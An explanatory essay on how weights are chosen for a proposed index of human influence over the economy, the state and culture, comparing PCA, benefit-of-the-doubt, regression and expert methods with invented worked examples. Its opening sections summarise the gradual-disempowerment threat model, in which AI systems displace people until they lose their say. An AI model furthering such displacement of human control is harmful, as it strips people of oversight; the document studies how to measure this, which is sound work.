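# Who Sets the Weights in an Index of Human Influence

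## What an index of human influence is and what its weights do

An index of human influence measures, in a single number, how much people still shape what the economy, the state and culture do. People shape these systems directly, by making decisions as voters, buyers or managers, and indirectly, because the systems depend on them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. AI systems could weaken both kinds of influence as they take on more work and more decisions. Such an index would be a composite index, which combines several measurements (indicators) by a fixed rule. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The rule needs weights, the numbers that fix how much each measurement counts. Different weights can rank the same societies differently on the same data, so it matters who or what sets them. Ecologists use the term "human influence index" for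 an unrelated measure of the pressure of human activity on land.

### Gradual disempowerment and its indicators

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the systems that society depends on, without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending around 70%, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, both sources of influence weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much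 as states with large oil revenues have less reason to listen to theirs. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, because firms and governments that insist on human involvement are outcompeted by those that do not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of this account and of a related one by Kasirzadeh. Even people who doubt parts of the forecast may want to know whether human influence is growing or shrinking.

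To detect such a loss, Kulveit and colleagues proposed indicators for each of the three systems. The economic indicators include labour's share of GDP, a separate AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the scale of AI spending that no human supervises. The cultural indicators include how much widely consumed content humans primarily create, and how common and how deep personal relationships between people and AI systems have become. The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether people can still understand the law; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; and the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms. Statistics on labour's share of GDP go back more than a century, but it is hard to say even what one would count to measure the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms.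 Kulveit and colleagues grant that many of these systems lack an external reference point to measure against.

The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed metrics fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. No choice of weights can fix this. If everyone lets AI write all their code, programmers may have lost influence over software, or they may simply get more done. An official who approves whatever an AI system recommends is in a worse position than one who uses the same system to check a decision, yet both count equally as users. The post suggests reading adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned. Without that evidence, an index maker may count a loss of influence as a gain, or the reverse.

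### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no working composite index of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, and the measures it would combine are not settled. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They proposed three, based on which groups have the power to settle a decision.

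Some partial efforts exist. The web page *Tracking AI Influence* collects separate indicators of AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems and has a news feed on gradual disempowerment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) offers dashboards that cover only the economy, including AI adoption by workers and firms and signs of an AI-driven economic takeoff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), but only as conceptual shorthand, and it does not specify how influence is spread among people. A proposal for an *AI Power Disparity Index* concerns how power is distributed among groups with a stake in AI.

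The proposal closest in form to an index of human influence covers culture only. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, sketched a "Cultural Human Influence Index" with four parts, each running from 0 to 1:

- production, the share of the public's attention that goes to work not generated by AI;
- selection, the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans meaningfully oversee;
- participation, the share of social interaction time that people spend with other people;
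- diversity, the variety of AI-generated culture compared with that of human culture in the same place.

The index is a weighted sum of four parts, and citizens' assemblies in each jurisdiction set the weights. Sahoo also has the assemblies set the weights within the production part, which determine how much music counts relative to film or the spoken word. Sahoo has computed no scores, so nobody yet knows how any real place would score.

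Two composite indices already in use measure related things. One is Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026), a monthly score from a website on AI governance for how far AI "has taken over". On its scale, 0 is the position on the day ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and 100 is the point where AI would effectively be in charge. The score for October 2026 was 40.5. Its five parts are what AI does on its own, what it can do, how much people rely on it, what it has broken, and money and compute. These describe AI more than human influence. For instance, a rise in data-centre spending raises the score even if human executives chose all of it.

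The other is older and does not concern AI. The Agency Index in Global Solutions Initiative's *The Recoupling Dashboard* (2020) scored 35 countries from 2007 to 2018 on people's ability to influence their own economic fortunes. It averages five equally weighted components: labour market insecurity, vulnerable employment, life expectancy, years in education and confidence in the national government. In 2018 Switzerland scored highest, at 0.94, and India lowest, at 0.19, though India and four other countries had data for only three of the five components. The index shows that a composite measure of something as abstract as agency is feasible. However, it measures people's influence over their own livelihoods, and a country could score well even if its people lost their say over the direction of the whole economy.

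### From indicators to one number

Suppose that someone does build the missing index. The indicators come in different units: a percentage of GDP, hours of conversation, pages of legislation. Before adding them up, the index maker has to put them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide that OECD statisticians wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes several ways to do it. Standardisation subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, so that a score records how unusual a case is. Distance to a reference compares each value with a target or a benchmark country. The min-max method, which the examples here use, stretches every indicator over the same range:

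score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the minimum for labour's share of national income is 30% and the maximum is 60%, a society where labour receives 54% scores 100 × (54 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 80. For an indicator where a higher value means less human influence, such as the AI share of GDP, the index maker subtracts the result from 100.

If an index's endpoints are the lowest and highest values in each year's data, the index can't detect a loss that affects every society equally. For example, if labour's share fell by ten percentage points everywhere, the minimum and maximum would also fall by ten points, and every score would stay the same. An index meant to detect a slow worldwide decline therefore needs endpoints that stay fixed over time.

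With the scores on one scale, the usual next step is a weighted sum. Write x1, x2 and x3 for the scores of the economy, the state and culture. Each of these three is a domain, a group of indicators about one area of human influence. Then

index = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3

where the weights w1, w2 and w3 are zero or more and add up to one. A domain score is often a weighted sum in its turn, built from the indicators inside it. An index maker who skips the domains and gives every indicator the same weight has still weighted the domains, because, as the OECD handbook notes, the one with the most indicators then counts most. Five economic indicators and two cultural ones would make the economy count two and a half times as much as culture, perhaps only because economic statistics are easier to find.

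In the AI Overlord Index, for example, the October scores for the five parts above were, in order, 65.3 (weighted 32%), 51.0 (22%), 24.8 (20%), 16.5 (14%) and 54.3 (12%). The weighted sum is 45.9, from which the Bureau of AI subtracts 5.4 points for AI rules in force. Equal weights would have given 42.4 before that deduction.

The ratio of two weights in such a sum is the trade-off rate between their domains, though most people read a weight as importance and take a weight of one half on the economy to mean that the economy matters most. If the economy score falls by one point, the index drops by w1, and the state score has to rise by w1/w2 points to bring it back. With a weight of 1/2 on the economy and 1/4 on the state, two points gained in the state make up for one point lost in the economy. In the AI Overlord Index, one more point on what AI does on its own has the same effect on the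 index as 2.7 more points on money and compute.

The OECD handbook treats this gap between the intended and the actual meaning of weights as an inconsistency in common practice. Kovacic's *Step 5 Weighting methods*, training slides for the Joint Research Centre, distinguishes the two meanings as "explicit" and "implicit" importance. Someone may believe that the economy is twice as important as the state and still deny that a one-point gain in labour's share makes up for a two-point loss of democratic control. No one can judge that trade-off without knowing what a point stands for. With endpoints of 30% and 60%, one point of the economy score is 0.3 percentage points of national income. With endpoints of 0% and 60%, it is 0.6, so the same weights imply a different trade-off.

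In a weighted sum the trade-off rate is also constant. Losing ten points lowers the total by the same amount whether a component falls from 100 to 90 or from 10 to 0. A society with 100 for the economy, 100 for culture and 0 for the state would score 66.7 under equal weights, even though its people have no influence on their government. The Agency Index shows a milder case. Over the decade it covers, confidence in the national government fell dramatically in the United States, yet the country's overall score has recovered since 2013 because the other components made up for the loss. Whether that is a fault depends on what the index is for. Other formulas, such as a geometric mean, make low scores harder to offset, but they need weights too.

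The theory of gradual disempowerment gives its own reason to distrust an index that easily lets gains in one system offset losses in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one system tend to spread to the others, and that a rescue in one place can shift the burden to another. If a state supports its citizens out of AI-generated wealth, households keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. A weighted sum would offset the loss of influence over the state with the gain in influence over the economy, although in their account the gain caused the loss and could later be undone by it.

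### Three invented societies

A small example shows how the weights affect an index. Society A has kept much of its human workforce, but its government relies largely on AI advice that few officials can check. Society B's voters and officials have kept firm control of the state, but AI has taken over much of the economy. Society C has a middling level of human influence in every area. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean more human influence.

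| | Economy | State | Culture | Equal weights | Half on the economy | Half on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 80 | 40 | 60 | **60** | **65** | 55 |
| Society B | 45 | 75 | 55 | 58.3 | 55 | **62.5** |
| Society C | 60 | 60 | 58 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 |

In the last two columns, one domain gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. Under equal weights, A leads narrowly. With half the weight on the economy, A leads B by ten points, but with half on the state, B comes first and A last. C hardly moves because its three scores are close together. Only the weights change between columns, while the societies stay the same. The scores alone can't rank any two of the societies, because no society does at least as well as another in all three domains.

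The choice of endpoints can also change the ranking unnoticed. Suppose the economy score rests on labour's share alone, with the earlier endpoints of 30% and 60%. A's score of 80 then stands for a labour share of 54%, B's 45 for 43.5% and C's 60 for 48%. If the lower endpoint moves to zero, the three economy scores become 90, 72.5 and 80. Under equal weights, A now has 63.3, B 67.5 and C 66, so B moves from last to first although the weights haven't changed.

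There are several ways to set the weights, and existing indices already use most of them. Statistical methods can derive weights from how the indicators vary. The Social Progress Index, on Kovacic's list, uses one of these methods, principal component analysis. Experts can choose the weights, as they do for the Environmental Performance Index. The public can choose them through surveys or assemblies of the kind Sahoo has in mind, or each reader can choose their own. An index maker can also weight the domains equally, which is the most common practice, or derive the weights from a stated principle about what human influence is.

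## The case for letting the data set the weights

Statistical weights are meant to avoid the accusation that someone chose the weights to favour a particular result. If a published formula turns the indicator values into weights, no panel imposes its opinions, and anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Supporters also argue that a formula that takes correlations into account could correct for overlap between indicators. For example, labour's share of national income and the share of households that live mainly on wages tend to rise and fall together, so an index that gives them equal weights counts much the same thing twice.

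The *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report* (2025), which compares the influence of countries, derives all its weights by algorithm to avoid expert scoring. *Data-driven weights and restrictions in the construction of composite indicators*, a study of the index that classifies Croatian territorial units for development policy, aimed to produce "non-subjective weights". The same approach seems to suit an index of human influence, because no agreed theory fixes how much culture should count relative to the economy, and a government with a low score would have a strong incentive to attack the panel that chose the weights.

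### Weights from principal component analysis

The most common formula is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most across societies. Suppose that, for the three domains in the earlier examples, the economy and state scores correlate at 0.8 across many societies, while culture correlates at only 0.1 with each of them. Where people keep influence over the economy, they would usually keep it over the state too, but neither score would help much in predicting the culture score.

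The analyst first standardises the scores, so that each domain has a variance of one, and sets out the correlations in a matrix:

| | Economy | State | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| State | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Culture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores, a1x1 + a2x2 + a3x3. The coefficients are called loadings, and their squares must add up to one, because otherwise the analyst could increase the variance just by using larger coefficients. The first component is the sum with the largest possible variance. Each later component has the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as domains.

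The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the matrix. They are easy to find here because the economy and the state have identical rows apart from their order, so they get the same loading, a, and culture gets another, b. The first component then has to satisfy

1.8a + 0.1b = λa

0.2a + b = λb

where λ is its variance. The larger solution is λ = 1.82, with b about a quarter of a. The other two components have variances of 0.98 and 0.20. Together the three add up to 3, the number of domains, so the first component accounts for 1.82/3, or 61%, of the total variance, the second for 33% and the third for 7%.

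Next the analyst decides how many components to keep. Standard practice, according to the OECD handbook, is to keep components that have eigenvalues above one, individually explain more than 10% of the variance, and together explain more than 60%. The first component meets all three criteria on its own, and the second has an eigenvalue just below one.

The last step turns loadings into weights. The first component has loadings of 0.70 for the economy, 0.70 for the state and 0.17 for culture. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.11. The handbook squares the loadings before scaling them, because a squared loading reflects how much of an indicator's variance the component explains. This gives weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.03.

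### Moving together is not the same as mattering

Suppose that people in one society lose most of their influence over culture, and its culture score drops from 60 to 10 while the other two scores hold. The index falls by about 5 points with the first set of weights and by 1.4 with the squared loadings. The same drop in the economy score would lower the index by 22 points or more. Culture gets a low weight only because it correlates weakly with the other two domains, not because it is less important, and its weight would be zero if it were wholly uncorrelated with them. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) says that PCA weights answer "what varies most?" and not "what matters most?". The OECD handbook, which teaches the method, likewise says that such weights do not measure an indicator's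 theoretical importance.

This is a serious fault in an index of human influence. AI systems could displace human writers, musicians and companions in places where most people still have jobs and votes. As that happened in more places, culture's correlations with the other domains would fall, and so would its weight, making the index less sensitive to the loss as it spread.

A defender could answer that the domains aren't separate. If influence over one system supports influence over the others, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, then the three scores may all be signs of one underlying strength, and the index should measure what they share. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues distinguish between reflective and formative models. In a reflective model, a hidden quantity causes the indicators, which are interchangeable signs of it. In a formative model, the indicators make up the concept, and dropping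 one changes what the index measures. Human influence over culture seems to be part of human influence, not a symptom of it. Even if the domains tend to move together in the long run, people would want to be warned when the first one falls.

The argument about overlap is also weaker than its supporters suggest. Equal weights give the two overlapping domains, economy and state, a combined 0.67 of the total. The first component gives them 0.89, so it counts the overlap more heavily. To correct for overlap, the analyst has to keep further components.

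Keeping a second component changes the weights a great deal. Its eigenvalue is 0.98, and the rules, applied strictly, would exclude it. But the handbook keeps a component with an eigenvalue of 0.9 in its own worked example, the Technology Achievement Index. The analyst rotates the two components so that each domain loads mainly on one, then weights each component by the variance it explains. Culture now gets a weight of 0.36, more than either of the other domains.

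The Southeast Asia report uses a different rule, which multiplies each indicator's absolute loading on each component by the variance that component explains, then adds up the products. The report then averages these weights with two other sets. One is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly an indicator's values are spread. The other, CRITIC, in its standard form gives the most weight to indicators that vary widely and correlate little with the rest, which is nearly the opposite of what a first component does. The table applies these rules, except entropy, to the same correlation matrix.

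| Rule | Economy | State | Culture | Points lost if culture falls by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component, squared loadings | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| First component, plain loadings | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| All components, loadings times variance | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 14.7 |
| Two rotated components | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 17.9 |
| CRITIC, with equal standard deviations | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.45 | 22.5 |

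Anyone can repeat each of these calculations, as their supporters claim, but opinion still enters because somebody has to choose which calculation to use. The Croatian study derived weights from real data by PCA and by linear programming, and the different schemes put territorial units into different categories.

### PCA as a check on structure

Some researchers accept all this and use PCA only to see which indicators belong together, then set the weights in some other way. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025), for example, computed loadings for its indicators of diversity and proximity, found that the highest loadings were spread over several components, and concluded that no indicator was redundant. It kept them all and weighted them equally. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues do consider PCA weights reasonable within a domain whose indicators should move together, which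 is how the Social Progress Index uses them, but not for combining domains that need not be correlated.

In the worked example, the check places the economy and state scores on one component and the culture score on another. An index maker would learn that, in this sample, the first two carry much the same information.

A correlation of 0.8 between the economy and state scores does not determine how to weight them. If they measure the same thing, it makes sense to merge them and give culture half the weight. If they are two kinds of influence that usually survive or fail together, each deserves its own share, just as a doctor would not stop caring about the kidneys because kidney and heart disease often occur together. Checking the correlation is therefore useful, especially for choosing indicators within a domain, but someone still has to judge how much weight each domain gets. *Purely analytic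 composites* (2026) argues that once someone has justified those weights on principle, it is hard to justify letting variances and correlations alter them.

### Small samples, negative weights and new data

PCA also needs more data than an index of human influence is likely to have. The OECD handbook lists several rules of thumb for the number of cases and states that none has a scientific basis. The most popular rule is ten cases per indicator. Others set the minimum at three or five per indicator, or at 100, 150 or 200 cases in total. Under the ten-case rule, an index with 20 indicators would need 200 countries, which is more than the 193 members of the United Nations.

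When there are few cases, the weights depend partly on chance. In a sample of 30 societies, a correlation of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.18, so a second sample could easily show −0.1. Culture's loading would then be −0.17, and the index would rise when people lost influence over culture.

Negative weights of this kind arise easily when domains are negatively correlated. Among the three invented societies of the previous section, the economy score is high where the state score is low. PCA on those three gives a first component that explains 99% of the variance, with loadings of 0.58 for the economy, −0.58 for the state and 0.57 for culture. An index built on it would count the loss of democratic control as a gain. Three cases are too few for PCA, but da Silva Vieira and colleagues got a similar result with ten. They applied 17 methods to fictitious data on ten countries, with two environmental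 and three social indicators. The first component gave the environmental indicators negative weights, and the country with the worst score on both ranked first. The PCA ranking had a correlation of only 0.55 with the ranking from a simple average, while 13 of the 16 methods other than the simple average reached 0.88 or more. The researchers had built two countries with lopsided scores into the data, so the test shows how the failure happens but not how often.

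One remedy is to forbid negative weights. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026) compares standard PCA with a non-negative version, after reversing indicators where needed so that a higher value always means progress. That step alone wouldn't remove the negative weight here, because all three domain scores above already point the same way. Non-negative PCA removes it, but on the three societies it puts half the weight on the economy, half on culture and none on the state, so people could lose all control of their government without any effect on the score.

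The weights also change when new data arrive. If next year's figures put culture's correlation with the other two domains at 0.3 instead of 0.1, its first-component weight rises from 0.11 to 0.23. A society whose scores had not changed would then get a different index value. This is awkward for a measure meant to track a slow decline, because readers can't tell a change in human influence from a change in the formula. The index maker can freeze the weights at a base year, but then has to defend the choice of year.

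### Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting

Another family of methods allows weights to differ between societies. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each society the weights that produce its highest score, within limits. It comes from data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing the efficiency of organisations. In 1991, Melyn and Moesen first used it to compare countries' economic performance.

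A fourth invented society, D, shows how it works. D scores 50 in every domain. Its weights are the solution of a small linear programme, a problem of making a weighted sum as large as possible while other weighted sums stay under a ceiling:

maximise 50w1 + 50w2 + 50w3

subject to

80w1 + 40w2 + 60w3 ≤ 1 (Society A)

45w1 + 75w2 + 55w3 ≤ 1 (Society B)

60w1 + 60w2 + 58w3 ≤ 1 (Society C)

with no weight below zero. D must not exceed 1 either, though that never matters here because C beats it in every domain. The weights need not add up to one, since the ceiling fixes their scale. The best that D can do is w1 = 0, w2 = 0.0016 and w3 = 0.0156, which ignores the economy and counts culture ten times as much as the state. D then scores 0.86. With those same weights A and C score 1, so even on the terms most favourable to it D has been outperformed. The analyst then solves the same problem again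 for each of the other societies.

Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008), in *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*, defend the method as a way to respect each country's own priorities. Nobody knows those priorities directly, but the paper suggests that a country that does relatively well on an indicator has probably treated it as important. Fixed weights would penalise the country for pursuing one goal at the expense of another. The paper has in mind the European Union, where member states resent a common standard from the centre. A country can't blame a bad result on the weights, because any others would have made it look worse. In the OECD handbook's words, policy-makers "could not complain about unfair weighting". *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores organisations on how efficiently they use AI models, adopts the method for the related reason that it finds no principled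 basis for fixing weights in advance.

Letting the data set the weights also means the analyst can use raw data without normalising it, because the weights adjust to the units. The analyst then doesn't have to choose endpoints, a choice that reversed a ranking in the previous section. The choice returns for indicators where less is better, such as the AI share of GDP, because the analyst has to reverse them by subtracting them from some chosen number.

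Because each society gets the weights that suit it best, the method often gives different societies the same top score. A scores 1 when only the economy counts, and B when only the state counts. C scores 1 when the economy and the state count equally, because those two scores add up to 120 in all three societies. A society with 100 for the economy and zero for both the state and culture would also score 1. In the ten-country test by da Silva Vieira and colleagues, the country with the worst results on all three social indicators shared the top score.

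The usual solution is to limit how much each indicator may contribute to the score. Cherchye and colleagues took their limits from 11 experts, who each divided 100 points among seven indicators of the knowledge economy. The lowest and highest allocations for each indicator became its limits. Firms' online dealings with public authorities, for instance, had to supply between 8% and 35% of a country's score. Under these limits, Denmark scored 100%, Austria 91% and Germany 79%. Cherchye and colleagues see the use of ranges as a strength, because experts who would never agree on exact weights may agree on a range. However, one expert gave no points to the reading skills of 15-year-olds, so the lower limit for that indicator was zero and it could still have been left out of a country's score.

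Whoever sets the limits can decide whether the societies tie or one comes first, even when choosing between limits that both sound moderate. If every domain must supply at least 20% of a society's score, A, B and C still tie at 1. If the minimum is 30%, C, the evenly balanced society, comes first with a score of 1. A scores 0.94, although it led under equal weights, and B scores 0.93.

The defence from priorities fits human influence badly because it assumes that a strong score results from a choice. That is plausible for public spending on research or health, but nobody chooses gradual disempowerment. If people have lost their say over culture, their low score doesn't mean they cared little about it, yet the method would still reduce the weight on culture for them.

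Koronakos, Smirlis and colleagues, in *Review and Improvements on OECD Better Life Index*, object that weights which differ by country also give no common basis for comparing or ranking countries. They propose a single set of weights for all countries, chosen to minimize the total gap between the countries' scores and 1. A variant minimizes only the largest gap, for analysts who care most about the countries that do worst.

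This restores the yardstick, but the weights still don't reflect importance. Applied to A, B and C, the first version puts half the weight on the economy, half on the state and next to nothing on culture, because those weights bring all three societies to 1. When D is added to the sample, about 91% of the weight goes to culture, 9% to the state and almost none to the economy. The two solutions are nearly tied in this example, so a small change is enough to switch the result, and the rule provides no other basis for choosing between them.

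Finally, benefit-of-the-doubt scores don't show a shared decline, and neither do scores with endpoints taken from each year's data. If every score in every society fell by half, each weight would double and the results would stay the same. The OECD handbook suggests an external benchmark for a related problem, which is that a leading country's progress never shows in its results. If that benchmark stayed fixed, it would also reveal a shared decline.

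### Weights from noise and from regression

The unobserved components model uses the data to answer a narrower question. Researchers have applied it to indicators of governance. It treats each indicator as a noisy measure of something nobody can observe directly, and gives more weight to the less noisy ones. This is sensible for several surveys of the same thing, such as trust in courts. It doesn't help to weigh courts against music, because the difference between them isn't one of accuracy.

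Regression goes further and estimates how much each indicator contributes to an outcome. The analyst fits an equation of the form

outcome = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + b3x3 + error

and uses b1, b2 and b3, scaled to add up to one, as the weights. Wellbeing researchers do this with life satisfaction as the outcome. The coefficients then have a clear meaning: the predicted difference in life satisfaction between societies that differ by one point on an indicator and are otherwise alike. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues object that this reduces wellbeing to what people report about their lives, and that a statistical association is not the same as importance. They make the same point about newer machine-learning models, which can pick up thresholds and diminishing returns that a straight line misses.

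For human influence, there is no agreed outcome for the indicators to predict. Anyone with a good overall measure of how far people steer the economy, the state and culture could publish that instead of the index. The available substitutes are partial. People's sense of control over their lives is easy to survey, but they may feel in control while AI systems select most of what they read and buy. How closely laws follow public opinion is less subjective, but it concerns only the state. Indicators of the state would probably predict it best and get most of the weight, so an analyst would largely set the weights by choosing the outcome.

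## The case for letting experts set the weights

If someone has to judge what matters before any formula can run, it makes sense to ask people who know the subject. A political scientist who has studied how governments lose power can explain why human control of the security forces may matter more than the complexity of legislation. Correlations can't show this, because no government has yet replaced its soldiers and police with AI. Experts can reason about it from related cases, such as states that live on oil revenue and depend little on their citizens. Experts' weights also stay the same when new data arrive, unlike PCA weights.

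Expertise seems most useful for setting weights within a domain. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development*, observe that ordinary citizens may have a feeling for how much cleaner air matters, but not for the relative importance of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. Similarly, most people could say how much they value having a voice in government, but few could compare AI's role in courts with its role in drafting laws. Experts with opposing interests also sometimes agree. In 1991, 400 German experts weighted a set of air pollution indicators, and Saisana and Tarantola report that their answers were very consistent, even though some worked in industry and others in the environmental sector.

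### Budget allocation

The German experts used budget allocation, the simplest of the expert methods. Each expert divides a fixed number of points, usually 100, among the indicators and gives more points to the more important ones. The average allocations become the weights. The organisers can then show everyone the result and repeat the exercise until the answers converge.

The table shows how three invented experts might divide 100 points among the three domains, and what their weights would mean for Societies A and B from the earlier examples.

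| | Economy | State | Culture | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 50 | 30 | 20 | **64** | 56 |
| Political scientist | 20 | 65 | 15 | 51 | **66** |
| Media scholar | 20 | 40 | 40 | 56 | **61** |
| Average | 30 | 45 | 25 | 57 | **61** |

The average of the three experts' weights puts B ahead, although the economist's weights alone put A ahead by eight points. The average is also closer to an equal split than any one expert's weights are, because the experts' strong opinions partly cancel out.

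Real panels can be just as divided. Forty-two experts from 10 countries and 28 organisations allocated points among the components of a tool that assesses rural poverty in developing countries. Kovacic found that the Indian experts largely agreed with those from the rest of the world, while the Chinese experts had very different views on ten of the components. He advises caution in averaging such judgments. For the Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor, 17 experts worked in three groups, which on average gave 43 points to cultural vibrancy, 35 to the creative economy and 22 to the enabling environment. The final weights were 40, 40 and 20, which removed the difference the experts had put between the first two.

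Budget allocation works for about ten indicators at most. Every point for one indicator has to come from another, so with a long list, experts keep going back to revise earlier choices. For an index of human influence with 20 indicators, experts would therefore need to work in two stages, first dividing points among the domains and then among the indicators in each.

The case for experts has a problem at the first of those stages. The OECD handbook recommends experts with a broad view of a field, so biodiversity experts rather than bird specialists should weight a biodiversity index. But when an index combines economic, social and environmental scores, the handbook treats the weights of those three scores as a political matter and names "ordinary voters" as the proper experts. By that reasoning, specialists should weight the indicators of influence over the state, but should not decide how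 much the state counts relative to culture.

Experts may also score indicators by urgency when the index maker has a different question in mind. According to the OECD handbook, they may give an indicator more points because they feel governments have done too little about it. An expert alarmed by the spread of AI companions might give culture 50 points this year, then 30 once regulators have acted. Such weights would shift from year to year, as PCA weights do.

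### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty proposed in the 1970s, experts compare indicators two at a time. They decide which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (nine times as important). Suppose an expert judges the state to be twice as important as the economy, the economy three times as important as culture, and the state four times as important as culture. Each answer also fixes its reverse, so the economy is half as important as the state.

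| | Economy | State | Culture | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| State | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Culture | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The analyst multiplies the three comparisons in each row and takes the cube root of the product (the geometric mean). Each domain's weight is its row's mean divided by the sum of the three means. Saaty's method uses the main eigenvector of the table, which gives the same weights when there are three domains. With these weights, Society B scores 63.0, C 59.8 and A 55.2, the reverse of their order under equal weights.

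The expert's answers don't quite fit together. If the state is twice as important as the economy, and the economy three times as important as culture, then the state should be six times as important as culture, not four. The consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are. When the analyst multiplies the table by the column of weights, perfectly consistent answers would return each weight multiplied by exactly three, the number of domains. Here the multiplier, λ, is 3.018. With n domains,

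consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.018 / 2 = 0.009

consistency ratio = 0.009 / 0.58 = 0.016

where 0.58 is the average index for tables of this size that someone has filled in at random. The usual rule of thumb accepts ratios up to 0.1, and some analysts accept 0.2. If the expert had called culture twice as important as the state, contradicting the other two answers, the ratio would have been 0.63, and the analyst would have had good reason to ask again.

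Budget allocation has no such check, but pairwise comparison requires many questions. Two comparisons would be enough to fix the weights of three domains, and the third serves only to test the others. With 20 indicators, 19 comparisons would be enough, but the full method requires 190. The scale can also force experts to be inconsistent. Kovacic gives the example of someone who considers one indicator four times as important as a second, and the second four times as important as a third. The first should then be 16 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at 9.

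A good consistency ratio shows only that an expert's answers agree with one another. An expert who wrongly believes that culture hardly matters can still be perfectly consistent. Another problem is that the question asks about importance, while a weighted sum uses the answers as trade-off rates. The expert above might be dismayed that, with these weights, an 18-point gain in the economy makes up for a ten-point loss in the state.

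### The Delphi method

Experts can also learn from each other before anyone averages their answers. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only from reading a definition differently. A panel could use Delphi rounds to refine either points or pairwise comparisons.

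*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The researchers chose this method because data on many of the risks are scarce and the field changes quickly. Both reasons apply equally to human influence. The experts rated the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years above 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against it.

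The study shows that a large panel can rate things as different as weapons, unemployment and false information on one scale, but the organisers had to write the scale first. Its top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The questionnaire therefore set the rate of exchange between lives, money and democracy before the experts answered, and more rounds would not have corrected it. An index of human influence would have the same problem with its endpoints.

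Ratings can also hide confusion. The experts had to rate the risk to the welfare of AI systems using a column about human and civil rights. Only their written reasons revealed that several had chosen their numbers because they were unsure how to apply that column, not because of how much they thought the risk mattered.

Other Delphi studies try to bring out disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round "Policy Delphi" on European AI governance, run in mid-2024, whose first round was designed to find the issues on which experts disagreed most. The study invited 203 experts and ended up with 29. A similar study of weights could be more informative than a consensus, because it would show whether experts disagree about what they value or about questions that evidence might settle, such as how institutions work.

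### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), by Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert, Seth Lazar, Ranjit Singh and Hoda Heidari, is the most detailed plan for using a Delphi process to build an index on a similar subject. They want to track how AI changes the distribution of power among the groups that develop, regulate and use it. They treat power as a relation between two actors, in which A has power over B if A's wishes change what B does, or is inclined to do, in the direction A wants. They therefore consider it futile to look for one absolute number for, say, a technology company's power over everybody else.

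Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they describe A's power over B by several dimensions:

- bases, the resources A can draw on, such as data, money or legal authority;
- means, the ways A uses them, such as passing a law or funding research;
- scope, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect;
- degree, how much A changes the probability that B acts in a certain way;
- costs, both what it costs A to exert influence and what it costs B to comply.

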